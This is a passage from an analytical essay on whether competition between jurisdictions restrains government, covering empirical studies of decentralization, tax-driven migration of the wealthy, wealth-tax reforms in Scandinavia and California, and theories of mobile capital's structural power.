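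Decentralization is harder to measure. Researchers have used local governments' share of all public revenue, their share of all public spending, and the number of jurisdictions in an area. Suppose a country's towns run the schools and hospitals but pay for them entirely with national grants. The country looks very decentralized if we measure the local share of spending. But a family that moves between towns still pays the same national tax, so the towns have no reason to compete on tax. Counting jurisdictions doesn't solve this problem, because fifty towns funded by grants would compete on tax no more than two would.

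Local governments' share of revenue is closer to what Brennan and Buchanan had in mind, but the standard figures, from the International Monetary Fund, exaggerate how many towns have real control over their taxes. They don't distinguish a tax that a town sets for itself from a fixed share of a national tax that it receives automatically.

Shares can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose local governments spend 10 percent of national income and the central government spends 20 percent, so the local share of spending is a third. If the central government then raises pensions by 5 percent of national income, total spending rises from 30 to 35 percent and the local share falls to 29 percent. Government has grown and decentralization has declined, which fits the hypothesis, but competition between towns caused neither change.

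### The tests since 1985

The economist Wallace Oates published the best-known early test in 1985. He compared 43 countries and, separately, the 48 contiguous US states, using data from a single date for each comparison. According to Golem, none of his measures of decentralization had a statistically significant effect that supported the hypothesis.

Later studies reached conflicting results. Forbes and Zampelli (1989) looked at 345 counties in 157 US metropolitan areas, where people can change counties without changing jobs, and did not find that counties with more rivals collected less revenue. Heil (1991), in *The Search for Leviathan Revisited*, found no significant relationship in two international samples. Marlow (1988), however, found that total US public spending between 1946 and 1985 was lower, relative to the economy, when state and local governments did a larger share of it. But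 growth in federal defense or pension spending would lower that share and raise total spending, so it could have produced this result without any change in competition.

*Reviving Leviathan* (2003), by the political scientist Jonathan Rodden, helped to explain the disagreement by distinguishing local governments funded by their own taxes from those funded by grants. Rodden compared 19 OECD countries, using averages for 1985 to 1995. Total government was smaller where local governments controlled the taxes that funded them, and larger where they relied on grants or a share of national taxes. Across 44 countries from 1978 to 1997, he also found that government grew faster as grants funded more of public spending. Central governments that gave more grants apparently did not cut their own programs to match, and local governments spent everything they received.

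Brennan and Buchanan would expect this, since they regarded revenue sharing as a cartel. In Billon's (2023) theoretical model, federal grants likewise remove any incentive for self-interested state governments to compete on tax.

However, voice alone could explain Rodden's result. Suppose a town with 1 percent of a country's taxpayers wants a $10 million bridge. If the country pays, the bridge costs the town's residents only $100,000, so they will demand it even if it is worth just $1 million to them. If the town has to pay, they will vote against it. Local taxes would therefore restrain spending even if nobody could move, so comparing local taxes with grants does not show how much of the restraint comes from exit.

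Later studies mostly support Rodden's view that it matters where local governments get their money. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) examined 18 OECD countries using better data on who controls each tax. The public sector was smaller where local governments had more of the taxing power and larger where they did more of the spending. *Decentralization as a constraint to Leviathan* (Ashworth, Galli and Padovano, 2013) separated long-run effects from short-run ones. In the long run, government was smaller where local governments raised more revenue and larger where they received more in grants. In the short run, local taxing powers made government grow, and it approached its long-run size only slowly. A country that gave its local governments new taxing powers might therefore see government expand for some time before it shrank.

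Some recent results do not support the hypothesis that decentralization restrains the size of government. *Fiscal decentralization and government size across Europe* (Makreshanska and Petrevski, 2017) covers 28 European countries from 1991 to 2011 and finds no support for the hypothesis when decentralization is measured by local revenue. Grants enlarged government only in the formerly communist countries. *Fiscal Decentralization, Flat Administrative Structure, and Local Government Size* (Zhang, Zhu and Hou, 2016) finds that local budgets in China grew when local governments gained more control over revenue, and grew much more when they gained more control over spending. But local budgets grow when local governments take over work from higher levels, so this result does not show that Chinese government grew overall.

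Makreshanska and Petrevski report that Italy's regional governments ran the health service mainly on central grants until the 1990s, and spending grew in every region. After Italy introduced a regional tax to pay for health care in 1996, the grants and regional health spending fell considerably. The timing fits Rodden's account, although Italy was also cutting its budget in those years to join the euro.

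Yeung (2009), in *The effects of fiscal decentralization on the size of government*, had enough studies to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Golem's review a year later still found little consensus. One reason may be that few countries let their local governments compete much on tax. According to Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, local and regional governments collected 55 percent of tax revenue in Canada, 53 percent in Switzerland and 47 percent in the United States in 2019, but the average for OECD countries was only about 20 percent. International comparisons therefore rely heavily on a few federations that differ from other countries in many ways.

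*Fiscal decentralization, democracy and government size* (Obeng, 2021) compared 76 countries between 1970 and 2013. Government was smaller where local governments did more of the spending, but this effect was weaker in more democratic countries, especially those where citizens take a direct part in decisions. Competition may matter less where voters already control their governments, or voters in those countries may want more public services. Obeng did not find the same pattern among developing countries alone.

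### Why honest governments would also tax less

A more basic problem with all of these tests is that competition can reduce taxes even if no government is greedy. Suppose two neighboring towns with honest councils each tax $100 million of income at 10 percent, and residents value each extra dollar spent on buses at $1.50. One council considers raising its rate to 11 percent to pay for more buses, but expects that $5 million of income would then move to the other town.

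The town's revenue would rise by only $450,000, from $10 million to $10.45 million. Spent on buses, that would be worth $675,000 to its residents, but the taxpayers who stayed would pay $950,000 more, so an honest council would leave the rate alone. If both towns raised their rates together, nobody would have a reason to move between them, and each would have another $1 million for buses, worth $1.5 million to its residents.

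Suppose two towns have councils that have never wasted a dollar. The easier it is to move between the towns, the lower their taxes will be, and both end up with too few buses. Agrawal and colleagues describe such underprovision as the typical result when governments compete for mobile capital. A researcher would still find smaller government where there was more competition, as the Leviathan hypothesis predicts. Oates mentioned this difficulty in a footnote to his 1985 study. To find out whether competition has curbed abuse, researchers need to know what the governments were trying to do.

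### Swiss towns where voters set the tax

Switzerland offers a way to investigate this because residents vote directly on taxes in some towns, while elected officials decide in others. Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, assume that voters choose taxes that suit them, whereas officials have some room to collect more. Another study they cite provides some evidence for this assumption, finding that Swiss cantons, the country's 26 member states, spent 12 percent less when they had to put budget decisions to a referendum.

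Their method relies on towns and cantons taxing the same incomes. When a town raises its tax, some people work less or leave the canton, so the canton loses revenue too. Suppose the canton loses 100,000 francs and spends equally on each resident. A town with 20 percent of the canton's people bears 20,000 francs of the loss, while a town with 1 percent bears only 1,000. Small towns therefore have less reason to keep taxes low, which pushes their taxes above the level that would be best for everyone. Competition with neighboring towns pushes taxes down, and this pressure is also stronger on small towns.

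Voters care about both effects because they use the canton's services as well as the town's. If voters set the tax, it could therefore be higher or lower in smaller towns, depending on which effect is stronger. Officials who only want revenue for the town don't care what the canton loses, so if they set the tax, it should be lower in smaller towns.

If smaller towns have higher taxes where voters decide but lower taxes where officials decide, competition must be restraining the officials, since honest governments alone could not produce that pattern. Competition must also be helping residents of the towns where officials decide, because the officials' greed and the shared tax base had both made taxes too high.

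Brülhart and Jametti tested this with income tax rates in 365 municipalities between 1990 and 2009. Together these places had about 48 percent of the Swiss population. In their main comparison, voters count as deciding if they set taxes at a town meeting or if major budget decisions require a referendum. They measure how small a town is within its canton by

n = 100 · (1 − town's population / canton's population)

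and treat a higher n as a sign of stronger competition. With D equal to 1 where officials decide and 0 where voters do, they estimate the tax rate t from

log t = b₁ · log n + b₂ · D + b₃ · D · log n + other factors

For a married couple with two children and a median income, b₁ was 0.40 and b₃ was −0.43. A 1 percent increase in n therefore raised their tax rate by 0.40 percent (b₁) where voters decided the rate and lowered it by 0.03 percent (b₁ + b₃) where officials did.

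| Who sets the tax | Effect on the tax rate of a 1% increase in n | Tax in a town with 1% of the canton's people, compared with a town with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | +0.40% | About 9% higher |
| Officials | −0.02% | About 0.5% lower |

In a town with 37 percent of its canton's people, the tax is estimated to be about 25 percent higher when officials set it than when voters do. In an average town, with 3 percent of its canton's people, it is only about 3 percent higher.

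However, the gap narrows mainly because voters set higher taxes in smaller towns. Officials' taxes barely change with town size, and the slight decrease is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agrawal and colleagues summarize the study as showing that taxes fall with fragmentation in less democratic places, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this. Brülhart and Jametti call it "weak" taming if officials' taxes merely rise less than voters' taxes as competition increases. Their theory implies that competition helped residents only if officials' taxes fell.

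Even the difference between the two kinds of town is uncertain. With controls for the towns' other characteristics, it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it is no longer significant when Brülhart and Jametti drop the towns with referendums and compare town meetings with officials who face no referendum. The difference persists when they follow each town over time, which rules out explanations based on lasting features such as geography or a conservative local culture. But this test relies on just 16 towns that changed how they set taxes. Their interpretation also requires higher taxes in smaller towns where voters decide, and in this test that pattern is no longer statistically clear.

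The assumption that direct democracy serves residents well may not hold everywhere either. Pettersson-Lidbom, who criticized the Swedish emigration study, found with a coauthor that Swedish municipalities governed by town meetings after 1919 often spent less on welfare than those with elected councils, apparently because local elites dominated the meetings. Brülhart and Jametti cite this research but think such dominance is much less likely in modern Switzerland.

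Despite these problems, their study comes closer than the others to testing Brennan and Buchanan's claim, because it compares governments that have more freedom to overtax with governments that have less. It offers some evidence that competition offsets officials' wish for more revenue, but does not establish that competition lowers taxes.

### What government size leaves out

Brülhart and Jametti expect competition to do more good outside Switzerland, because officials in most countries have more freedom than the Swiss officials they studied, whose voters can demand a referendum. This is a reasonable guess about taxes, but governments can also harm people without high taxes. The southern states that so many Black Americans left after 1880 taxed and spent little, so they would have looked well restrained in a test of the Leviathan hypothesis.

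A few studies measure more than the size of government. *The Economic Effects of Federalism and Decentralization* compares government effectiveness, productivity and happiness across countries, and finds that the details of a federal system matter. But none of the tests of the Leviathan hypothesis measures whether competition protects free speech or makes the police less violent.

What governments cut also matters. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* suggests that the public sector was smaller where local governments had more taxing power mainly because social security payments were lower. *Would less fiscal decentralization reduce public sector size across sectors in Europe?* found that between 2000 and 2009 decentralization reduced infrastructure and social spending the most and had no significant effect on health spending. Agrawal and colleagues explain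 that a state might limit payments to the poor because generous payments may attract poor people from elsewhere, while the taxes to fund them may drive rich people away. If AI left many people dependent on public payments, competition that kept those payments low would hurt them, even if it also prevented waste.

Lower taxes may not save residents much money if their government charges more for services such as garbage collection. *Decentralized Taxation and the Size of Government*, which studied Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998, found that where local governments collected more of the revenue, taxes were lower but fees for public services were higher.

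Competition for taxpayers also depends on governments needing their money. Swiss towns get over 70 percent of their tax revenue from personal income, so a town that drives residents away soon loses revenue. The tests all concern governments that depend heavily on taxing residents and ordinary businesses, so they cannot show how a town would behave if most of its revenue came from taxing a data center.

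The US and Swiss studies also concern local governments under a national constitution. A Swiss town cannot imprison its critics or stop them from moving to the next town, because national law forbids it. Swiss towns therefore compete under a higher authority that has already ruled out many of the worst things a government could do. The international studies compare countries, but they too measure competition within countries rather than between them.

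None of these tests tracks the people who move, so they can show that taxes are lower where people have more places to move to, but not whose departure governments feared.

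## Who moves for lower taxes or better rules?

Researchers who follow individual taxpayers have found that few people choose where to live because of taxes. Those who do are mostly foreigners, people who can work anywhere, and the very rich, so these are the people a government has reason to fear losing.

### Foreigners and natives

The migration elasticity measures how strongly people respond to taxes by moving. It is the percentage change in a place's population divided by the percentage change in the share of income residents keep after tax. In Brennan and Buchanan's formula, it is the part of e that comes from moving.

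Suppose a country has 1,000 residents who each earn $1 million, and cuts their tax rate from 50 to 45 percent. They now keep 55 percent of their income instead of 50, a tenth more. If the elasticity is 1.6, their number grows by about 16 percent, and the country collects $522 million instead of $500 million. If the elasticity is 0.02, only two people arrive and revenue falls to $451 million.

*Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research, describes Denmark's tax discount for highly paid people from abroad. It began in 1992 as a flat rate of 30 percent for up to three years, when the ordinary top rate was 68 percent. In the ten years before the reform, the number of foreigners earning enough to qualify had moved in step with the number earning slightly too little. After the reform, the number earning enough more than doubled relative to the number earning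 slightly too little. Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but hardly any came home for it.

Other studies in the survey found similar gaps between outsiders and locals.

| Group | Elasticity for outsiders | Elasticity for locals |
|---|---|---|
| Top earners in Denmark | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Top soccer players in 14 European countries | 1 | 0.15 |
| The top 1% of inventors in 8 rich countries | 1 | 0.03 |
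| Inventors in US states during the 20th century | 1.23 | 0.11 |

Part of the gap between foreigners and natives arises because the foreign population is smaller. If a tax cut brings in 100 foreigners and 100 returning natives, it may increase the foreign population by 10 percent and the native one by 0.1 percent. But natives would also leave behind family, friends and business contacts if they moved away, while a foreign engineer comparing job offers in Copenhagen and Zurich will have to build a new life in either city.

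Occupation matters for similar reasons. The number of foreigners who qualified for the Danish scheme grew more than fivefold in sports and entertainment, but less than twofold in other industries. A striker can move to a club abroad more easily than a lawyer can move to a foreign firm, because the lawyer has trained in one country's law and depends on clients there.

A government that can tax foreigners separately has good reason to offer them a lower rate. With an elasticity of 1.6, the revenue-maximizing rate on foreigners is 1 / (1 + 1.6), or about 38 percent. If everyone has to pay the same rate, movement between countries hardly limits that rate, because most residents are natives who will stay. Other responses, such as working less, would still limit it. Movement constrains tax rates more for regions within a country. Estimated elasticities for the richest 1 percent are 0.85 across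 Spanish regions and 2.0 in the Swiss canton of Obwalden.

Even for foreigners, taxes are a small part of what makes a country attractive. Kleven and colleagues compared 25 European countries and the United States from 2009 to 2015 and found no tendency for highly paid foreigners to gather where top tax rates were low. These foreigners made up 0.3 percent of the population in Belgium, where the top rate was 75 percent including payroll and consumption taxes, and 0.01 percent in Bulgaria, where it was 25 percent. Jobs, public services and the quality of government may contribute to the difference, but the effect of honest courts is much harder to measure than the effect of a tax rate.

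### Rich Americans mostly stay where they are

American states are a good place to look for tax migration, because people can move between them without a visa and some have no income tax. In a typical year about 500,000 people in the United States earn at least $1 million, according to Young's *Myth of Millionaire Tax Flight*. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Taxing the rich* reports that roughly 2.7 percent of them change states.

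In 2016 the sociologists Cristobal Young and Charles Varner and two Treasury economists published a study of every million-dollar earner's tax returns over 13 years. They found a little migration for lower taxes, mostly to Florida. The Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires?* explains that, excluding Florida, taxes seemed to have no effect on where the rich moved. Texas has no income tax either, so Florida's appeal may have more to do with its beaches than its taxes.

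A 2017 federal reform provided a better test by limiting how much state and local tax people could deduct from their federally taxable income. For a typical millionaire, this increased the difference in taxes between high-tax and low-tax states by about 3 percent of income. Two economists predicted in the *Wall Street Journal* that about 850,000 people a year would leave California and New York.

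Using tax records, Young and Lurie (2022) found in *Taxing the Rich* that millionaires in high-tax states were no more likely to move after the reform than before it, although those who did move became slightly more likely to choose a low-tax state. Because of the reform, California lost about 380 of its 81,000 millionaires and Texas gained about 140. Young and Lurie estimated the elasticity at 0.14.

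The same records show that owning a business keeps rich people in place, and the more the business earns, the less likely its owner is to leave. Having children in school has an even stronger effect. The small group of rich people who have no spouse, school-age children, business or home move often. Apart from them, the people who move most between states are poor.

Star scientists respond more strongly. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson 2017) followed the most prolific 5 percent of US patent holders from 1977 to 2010 and compared the numbers moving between each pair of states as tax differences changed. It estimates an elasticity of 1.8 for the yearly flow of movers, not for the number of residents. A 1 percent rise in after-tax income increases a state's number of star scientists by 0.4 percent a year for as long as the advantage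 lasts. By this estimate, New York's 2006 cut in its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent would add about 3 star scientists a year, or 30 over a decade. Academic scientists did not respond to personal taxes.

California's 2012 tax increase, which raised rates on high incomes by up to 3 percentage points, shows that a state can lose much of the extra revenue from a tax increase even if few people leave. Rauh and Shyu (2019), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, found that the yearly departure rate among people earning over $5 million rose from 1.5 to about 2.1 percent. Of the 66,936 taxpayers in the new top bracket, about 535 more left than usual. Within two years, changes in behavior had reduced the extra revenue by 61 percent. Departures caused only about a tenth of that loss, and the rest came from people who stayed and reported less income.

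The threat that rich residents will leave is only a small part of what restrains California's taxes on them. The state still has reason to worry about losing a few hundred of them, because taxpayers with incomes over $1 million pay about 40 percent of its individual income tax.

### Wealth taxes and the Norwegians in Switzerland

A tax on wealth gives the very rich a stronger reason to leave than most income taxes do, because they owe it every year even if they sell nothing. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) studied Sweden's unexpected repeal of its wealth tax and two earlier reforms in Denmark. The Swedish repeal made wealthy people 30 percent less likely to emigrate. But so few had been leaving that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run.

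For each extra dollar that such a tax raises, the government loses 22 cents to emigration and another 54 cents to changes in saving, investment and tax avoidance. When owners leave, employment at their companies falls by a third on average, mainly because some of the companies close. Other Swedish firms acquired 45 percent of the closed companies, and most of the workers soon recovered. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the emigration caused by a one-point increase in the tax would reduce total employment by only 0.02 percent.

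In 2022, Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and also raised its tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner, about $10 million, with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax stayed about the same. The richer group's yearly emigration rate rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent, while the other group's rate barely changed.

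Switzerland was the favorite destination for rich Norwegians. By late 2022, official records showed that 44 had moved there since 2009, 19 of them in 2022, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *More tax refugees flee Norway*. A tax treaty helps explain the choice. A Norwegian who moves to Switzerland can stop owing tax to Norway at once, but after a move to most other countries this takes three years. Switzerland also taxes wealth, at about 0.7 percent on a fortune of $1 billion in Zurich, according to Ma (2026) in *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth*.

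Estimates of what Norway lost vary widely. *Norway's Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away* (Heidelberger 2026) quotes a National Bureau of Economic Research paper which found that at most 100 people left because of the reforms of 2021 to 2024. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5 percent, and would have risen by 75 percent if nobody had left. Blandhol's model predicts that revenue will eventually fall by more than 80 percent as entrepreneurs keep leaving.

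The model draws on the burst of departures in 2022, which may have been unusual. That year, Norway tightened its tax on people who leave with untaxed gains, and many probably hurried to leave before the rules changed. The finance ministry estimates that emigrants took 134 billion kroner of such gains with them in 2022 but only 8 billion in 2023, according to Working with Norwegians' *Norway's Wealth Tax, Explained*. The paper Heidelberger quotes also dates most of the departures to 2022 and 2023. But Elmelund (2026), in *Slår alarm*, reported in August that more and more wealthy Norwegians were moving to Switzerland, and that a conservative politician, Nikolai Astrup, doubted they would ever return.

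### Britain and the counting of millionaires

For more than two centuries Britain let residents with a permanent home abroad, known as "non-doms," avoid British tax on foreign income they kept out of the country. In April 2025 it replaced this regime with a four-year exemption for new arrivals. Non-doms are the kind of people who respond most to taxes, since they are mostly foreigners with money and contacts elsewhere.

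BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025) included a forecast that Britain would lose 16,500 millionaires in 2025, more than any other country. Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaires have left the U.K. and taken $160 billion*, reported that the billionaires who had left were worth more than those who had stayed.

The forecast comes from Henley & Partners, which advises wealthy people on relocation and so benefits when they think many others are moving. Its data partner, New World Wealth, uses public sources such as LinkedIn, where people can list a city without living or paying tax there. A forecast of departures also doesn't show why people leave or how many would have left anyway. The Scandinavian studies avoid these problems by using population and tax registers, which cover everyone, and by comparing people whose taxes changed with similar people whose taxes did not.

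The $160 billion figure is also a poor guide to lost revenue. Britain has no annual wealth tax, and under the old regime it collected nothing on much of what non-doms earned abroad. When they leave, the treasury loses the tax they paid on British income and spending, which could still be a large sum. The best evidence comes from an earlier tax increase on wealthy temporary residents in Britain. According to Blandhol, a 2025 study by Advani and others found that emigration rose only modestly after that increase. The 2025 reform went further, so the response may be larger.

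### California's billionaire tax

California's Proposition 40 would have charged the state's billionaires a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth. To keep them from avoiding the tax by leaving, it would have applied to any who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. According to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*, they could have paid in five yearly installments from 2027, with a charge for deferring.

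The health care workers' union behind the measure had announced it in the fall of 2025, so billionaires had some weeks to move before the early date arrived. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire tax explained* warned that opponents were also likely to challenge the date in court. Even if it held up, the date could only prevent people from escaping this one tax. A billionaire who expected a second one could still leave, and the state would lose her yearly income tax. The state's budget analyst thought the measure would raise tens of billions of dollars but might reduce income tax revenue by up to $1 billion a year.

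California voters rejected Prop 40, a tax on billionaires, in November by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in a nearly complete count, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had opposed the tax, warning that it would drive the richest residents away. The union that backed it plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

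The threat of exit may have influenced the result, since the fear of departures was a leading argument against the tax. But billionaires also used voice on a scale that few other people can. The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Opponents outspent supporters more than ten to one. It is unclear from the result whether voters feared losing the billionaires or were persuaded by the advertising for other reasons.

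### Remote work and visas for sale

Most people who might prefer another jurisdiction's taxes or rules can't move there without finding a new job, and remote work removes that obstacle. Young and Lurie found that when the pandemic closed offices and schools in 2020, more American millionaires moved, and states with high taxes on the rich lost revenue. They suggest that ties to a place may matter at least as much as tax rates.

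In mid-2020, Barbados and Estonia introduced visas for "digital nomads," people who live in one country while working for employers or clients in another. Dozens of countries have since done the same. Applicants usually need a high income. Barbados asked for $50,000 a year, more than twice the country's output per person, and Estonia at first asked for about €3,500 a month.

The number of countries offering these visas is a poor measure of how many people use them. Few governments publish comparable figures, and some remote workers enter as tourists instead. Visa holders may also pay the host country little tax. Barbados and Croatia exempt holders' foreign earnings from income tax, so those countries benefit mainly from what holders spend on rent and restaurants. Spain offers many holders a flat rate of 24 percent, while Estonia treats those who stay more than half the year as ordinary taxpayers.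 None of these visas gives holders a vote in national elections, so if the rent doubles or the police turn hostile, their main recourse is to leave.

Investors can often gain residence without a job. The United Arab Emirates gives ten years' residence to people who buy property worth about $545,000, and in September 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a "gold card" for foreigners who give the US government $1 million. Existing residents sometimes object to these programs. Britain closed its investor visa in 2022 over worries about dirty money, and Spain ended its own in 2025 after complaints about housing costs.

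Countries select workers by similar traits. Canada awards points for youth, education, language and work experience. Refugees are the people who most clearly leave because of how a government behaves, but governments rarely compete for them. The UN refugee agency counted about 43 million refugees at the end of 2024. Competition for residents therefore works best for people who bring income, wealth or rare skills.

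Unequal freedom to move is a problem for the idea that people's choices can justify a government. *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, an essay on the blog Wyclif's Dust, argues that Dubai and Singapore derive their legitimacy from people choosing to live there, much as customers choose a brand of cornflakes. It adds that democracies are also trying harder to attract the "smartest and richest." The essay counts Dubai's Pakistani building workers among those who chose it, and they may well be better off there than at home. But a builder with one job offer abroad has much less choice than an accountant with offers from five cities, and his choice puts much less pressure on Dubai's ruler.

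### If skill were no longer scarce

If AI could do the work of engineers, scientists and accountants, governments would have little reason to award immigration points for a degree. People might still pay to watch human athletes and musicians, who already move more readily than most, but there are few such jobs, so wealth would become the main thing a newcomer could offer.

The wealthy might also become more willing to move. Owning a business now keeps rich people near their customers, employees and partners. Blandhol found that when Norwegian owners emigrated, their firms' revenues fell by 12.6 percent compared with firms whose owners stayed. If AI systems managed the firms, an owner could live anywhere without that loss, and might have little besides family and friends to keep her at home. The people who owned most of the wealth would then be more likely to move in response to taxes, at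 the same time as governments stopped needing everyone else's skills.

People without fortunes could stay in this market if they had an income they kept when they moved abroad. Someone receiving $50,000 a year from shares in AI companies would meet Barbados's original threshold as easily as a programmer does today.

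## Whose interests does mobile capital protect?

Rich people seldom move because of taxes, but they can send their money abroad. Some eighteenth-century writers hoped that this would protect everyone from bad rulers. A government that wants to keep owners' money has reason to give them the policies they want, so the effect on people who own little depends on whether those people want the same policies.

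### Movable wealth and the restraint of kings

Kings could seize land more easily than merchants' money, goods, ships and shares, because land cannot be moved or hidden. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman recounts how Montesquieu hoped rulers would be restrained by the bill of exchange, a written order that let a merchant pay in money in one city and collect it in another. He had in mind medieval kings who had tortured Jewish merchants for their money. Once merchants could use these bills to move wealth abroad, Montesquieu argued, such attacks would gain a ruler little, and "only good government brings prosperity."

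The Scottish economist James Steuart thought that rulers would need more skill and less force as private wealth became harder to seize. Adam Smith observed that a landowner belongs to the country where his estate lies, while an owner of capital is "a citizen of the world" and may leave if tax officials pry too much. Smith also saw that the loss of this capital would hurt other people, because the work it had paid for would stop.

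Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, turned this idea into an economic model of rulers who need revenue and give taxpayers a say over policy in order to get it. A simple example shows the reasoning. Suppose a town's merchants own goods worth 10 million crowns, and moving abroad would cost them 10 percent of that. The king rigs the courts in favor of his friends, which costs the merchants 4 percent. Write t for the tax, h for the harm from the king's policies and m for the cost of leaving, all as shares of the merchants' wealth. They stay as long as

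t + h ≤ m

The king can therefore tax them at no more than 6 percent, which brings him 600,000 crowns. If he hands the courts to independent judges, h falls to zero and he can collect 10 percent, or 1 million crowns. He will give up the courts if controlling them is worth less than 400,000 crowns to him. He has no such reason to please the landowners, because they cannot move their estates, however badly he treats them.

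The history only partly fits the model. English kings were strong enough to force great landowners to attend parliament, so representation may have begun partly as a duty that rulers imposed.

The king also bargains only with people whose wealth can move. Bates and Lien note that this can give particular private-sector groups control over policy, and they think it helps explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins. Peasants benefit from the merchants' threat to leave if the king reforms the ordinary courts, but he could instead set up a special court for merchants, much as Denmark taxes foreign engineers at a special rate. Peasants would also gain nothing from some of what the owners of mobile wealth want.

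| Policy | Why owners of mobile capital care | Effect on people who own little |
|---|---|---|
| Honest courts | They need to enforce contracts | Protects them too, if they can afford to sue |
| No arbitrary seizure of property | They could lose everything | Protects their homes and savings |
| Low taxes on capital | They keep more of their income | Less public revenue, though possibly higher wages |
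| Weak unions | They pay lower wages | Lower pay and less political influence |
| Freedom to protest | They may not care | Lets them use voice |

### The market as a prison

Hirschman thought Montesquieu's hopes looked less justified by the 1970s, when capital often fled countries that were planning to tax the rich or share the benefits of growth more widely. The threat of flight could block such reforms, and even when it didn't, it made them more expensive.

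Hirschman expected the threat of capital flight to be weaker in the largest countries, where owners of capital might feel they had nowhere comparable to send their money. They would rely more on voice, defending capitalism in public and accepting some reforms to show that it could improve. He thought Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States fitted this pattern. If AI capital stays concentrated in the United States, the US government may have more freedom to tax it than a small country would.

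The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a broader argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). He thought that many reforms of the market are automatically punished by unemployment and slow growth (Farrelly 2007, *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*). If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, for example, companies would hire fewer people and invest elsewhere, and voters would blame the government. Companies need not intend this as a punishment, since each is only protecting its own profits. Because governments cannot order private owners to invest, they have to offer inducements. Lindblom concluded that no market society could be fully democratic, although he observed that no democratic nation state had ever arisen without a market.

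Governments fear losing investment, which gives owners of capital influence over them even if the owners never lobby. This influence is called the structural power of capital, and it operates whoever wins elections. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees an example in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

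Lindblom's mechanism depends heavily on jobs. If machines did the work, nobody would lose a job when a company left, and its leverage would come mainly from the taxes it paid and any computing power the country needed. This would limit how far owners could push. Once the owners of a data center that employs nobody have bargained its tax down to zero, they can no longer threaten to take away jobs or revenue.

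### Sweden and the Wallenbergs

Sweden's Wallenberg family has controlled much of the country's industry even though the Social Democrats, the party closest to the labor unions, have been the strongest force in Swedish politics since 1932. Ara's *From banker to owner of half of Sweden* lists ABB, AstraZeneca, Ericsson and Electrolux among the companies the family controls, largely through foundations. Högfeldt (2003) argues in *The History and Politics of Corporate Ownership in Sweden* that the Social Democrats' influence helped a few old families stay in control. The state taxed personal wealth, inheritances and capital gains, which locked capital into established firms, and gave generous tax breaks for retained profits and research.

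According to the structural power thesis, owners may get low taxes on reinvested profits without asking, because a government that wants jobs can work out what large employers need. But the tax breaks alone do not show that nobody asked, and the Wallenbergs have spoken publicly. Before one election, Jacob Wallenberg warned in the *Financial Times* of "entrepreneurs leaving the country," which the political science site Good Authority cites as an example of structural power. Such a public warning is also voice, and it may influence voters who would not otherwise have thought about investment.

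Sweden's parliament voted unanimously to abolish inheritance and gift taxes in 2004, and abolished the wealth tax a few years later. A City AM opinion article, *‘Socialist’ Sweden has no problem with its billionaires*, defends these decisions on the grounds that high taxes had driven successful entrepreneurs abroad, along with their companies and ideas. However, Jakobsen and colleagues found that few wealthy Swedes had left because of the wealth tax.

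Governments may therefore tax owners lightly to prevent departures that would not have happened anyway. Brülhart and Parchet (2013), in *Alleged Tax Competition*, found this in Switzerland, where fear of losing rich residents was the most prominent argument for cutting inheritance taxes. Over 36 years of reforms, the number of high-income retirees in a canton responded relatively little to the tax, so the cuts benefited heirs but prevented few departures.

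### Taxes that leave investment alone

Owners' power also depends on which taxes a government uses. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the structural power thesis with a formal model and found it false as long as policy is settled. A government can then raise revenue without reducing investment by taxing only the profits that owners do not reinvest.

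Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, and the government takes 50 percent of whatever she withdraws from her company. She can spend $50 now, or reinvest the whole $100. If the investment earns 10 percent, she can withdraw $110 next year and spend $55 after tax. Waiting has earned her 10 percent, exactly as it would with no tax. In general, at tax rate t and interest rate r, she gives up 1 − t today to get

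(1 − t)(1 + r)

next year. The tax shrinks both amounts in the same proportion, so it does not affect her choice. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

The result changes if she expects the tax to rise. If the rate will be 60 percent next year, reinvesting leaves her only $44 to spend, so she would rather take the $50 now. A reform can therefore reduce investment while owners wait for it, even if it does no harm once it is in place.

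*Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion for capital that can leave the country. If the owner in the example takes her $100 abroad, she pays $50 in tax and invests the other $50 at 10 percent, which leaves her with $55. She would have the same amount if she stayed and the tax rate didn't change, so she has no reason to leave. If the rate rose to 60 percent, staying would leave her with $44. Mobility therefore constrains the government only when she expects the tax to rise.

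Sweden's tax breaks for retained profits followed a similar principle. But the model covers only taxes, and owners may still leave over wages, regulation or fear of nationalization.

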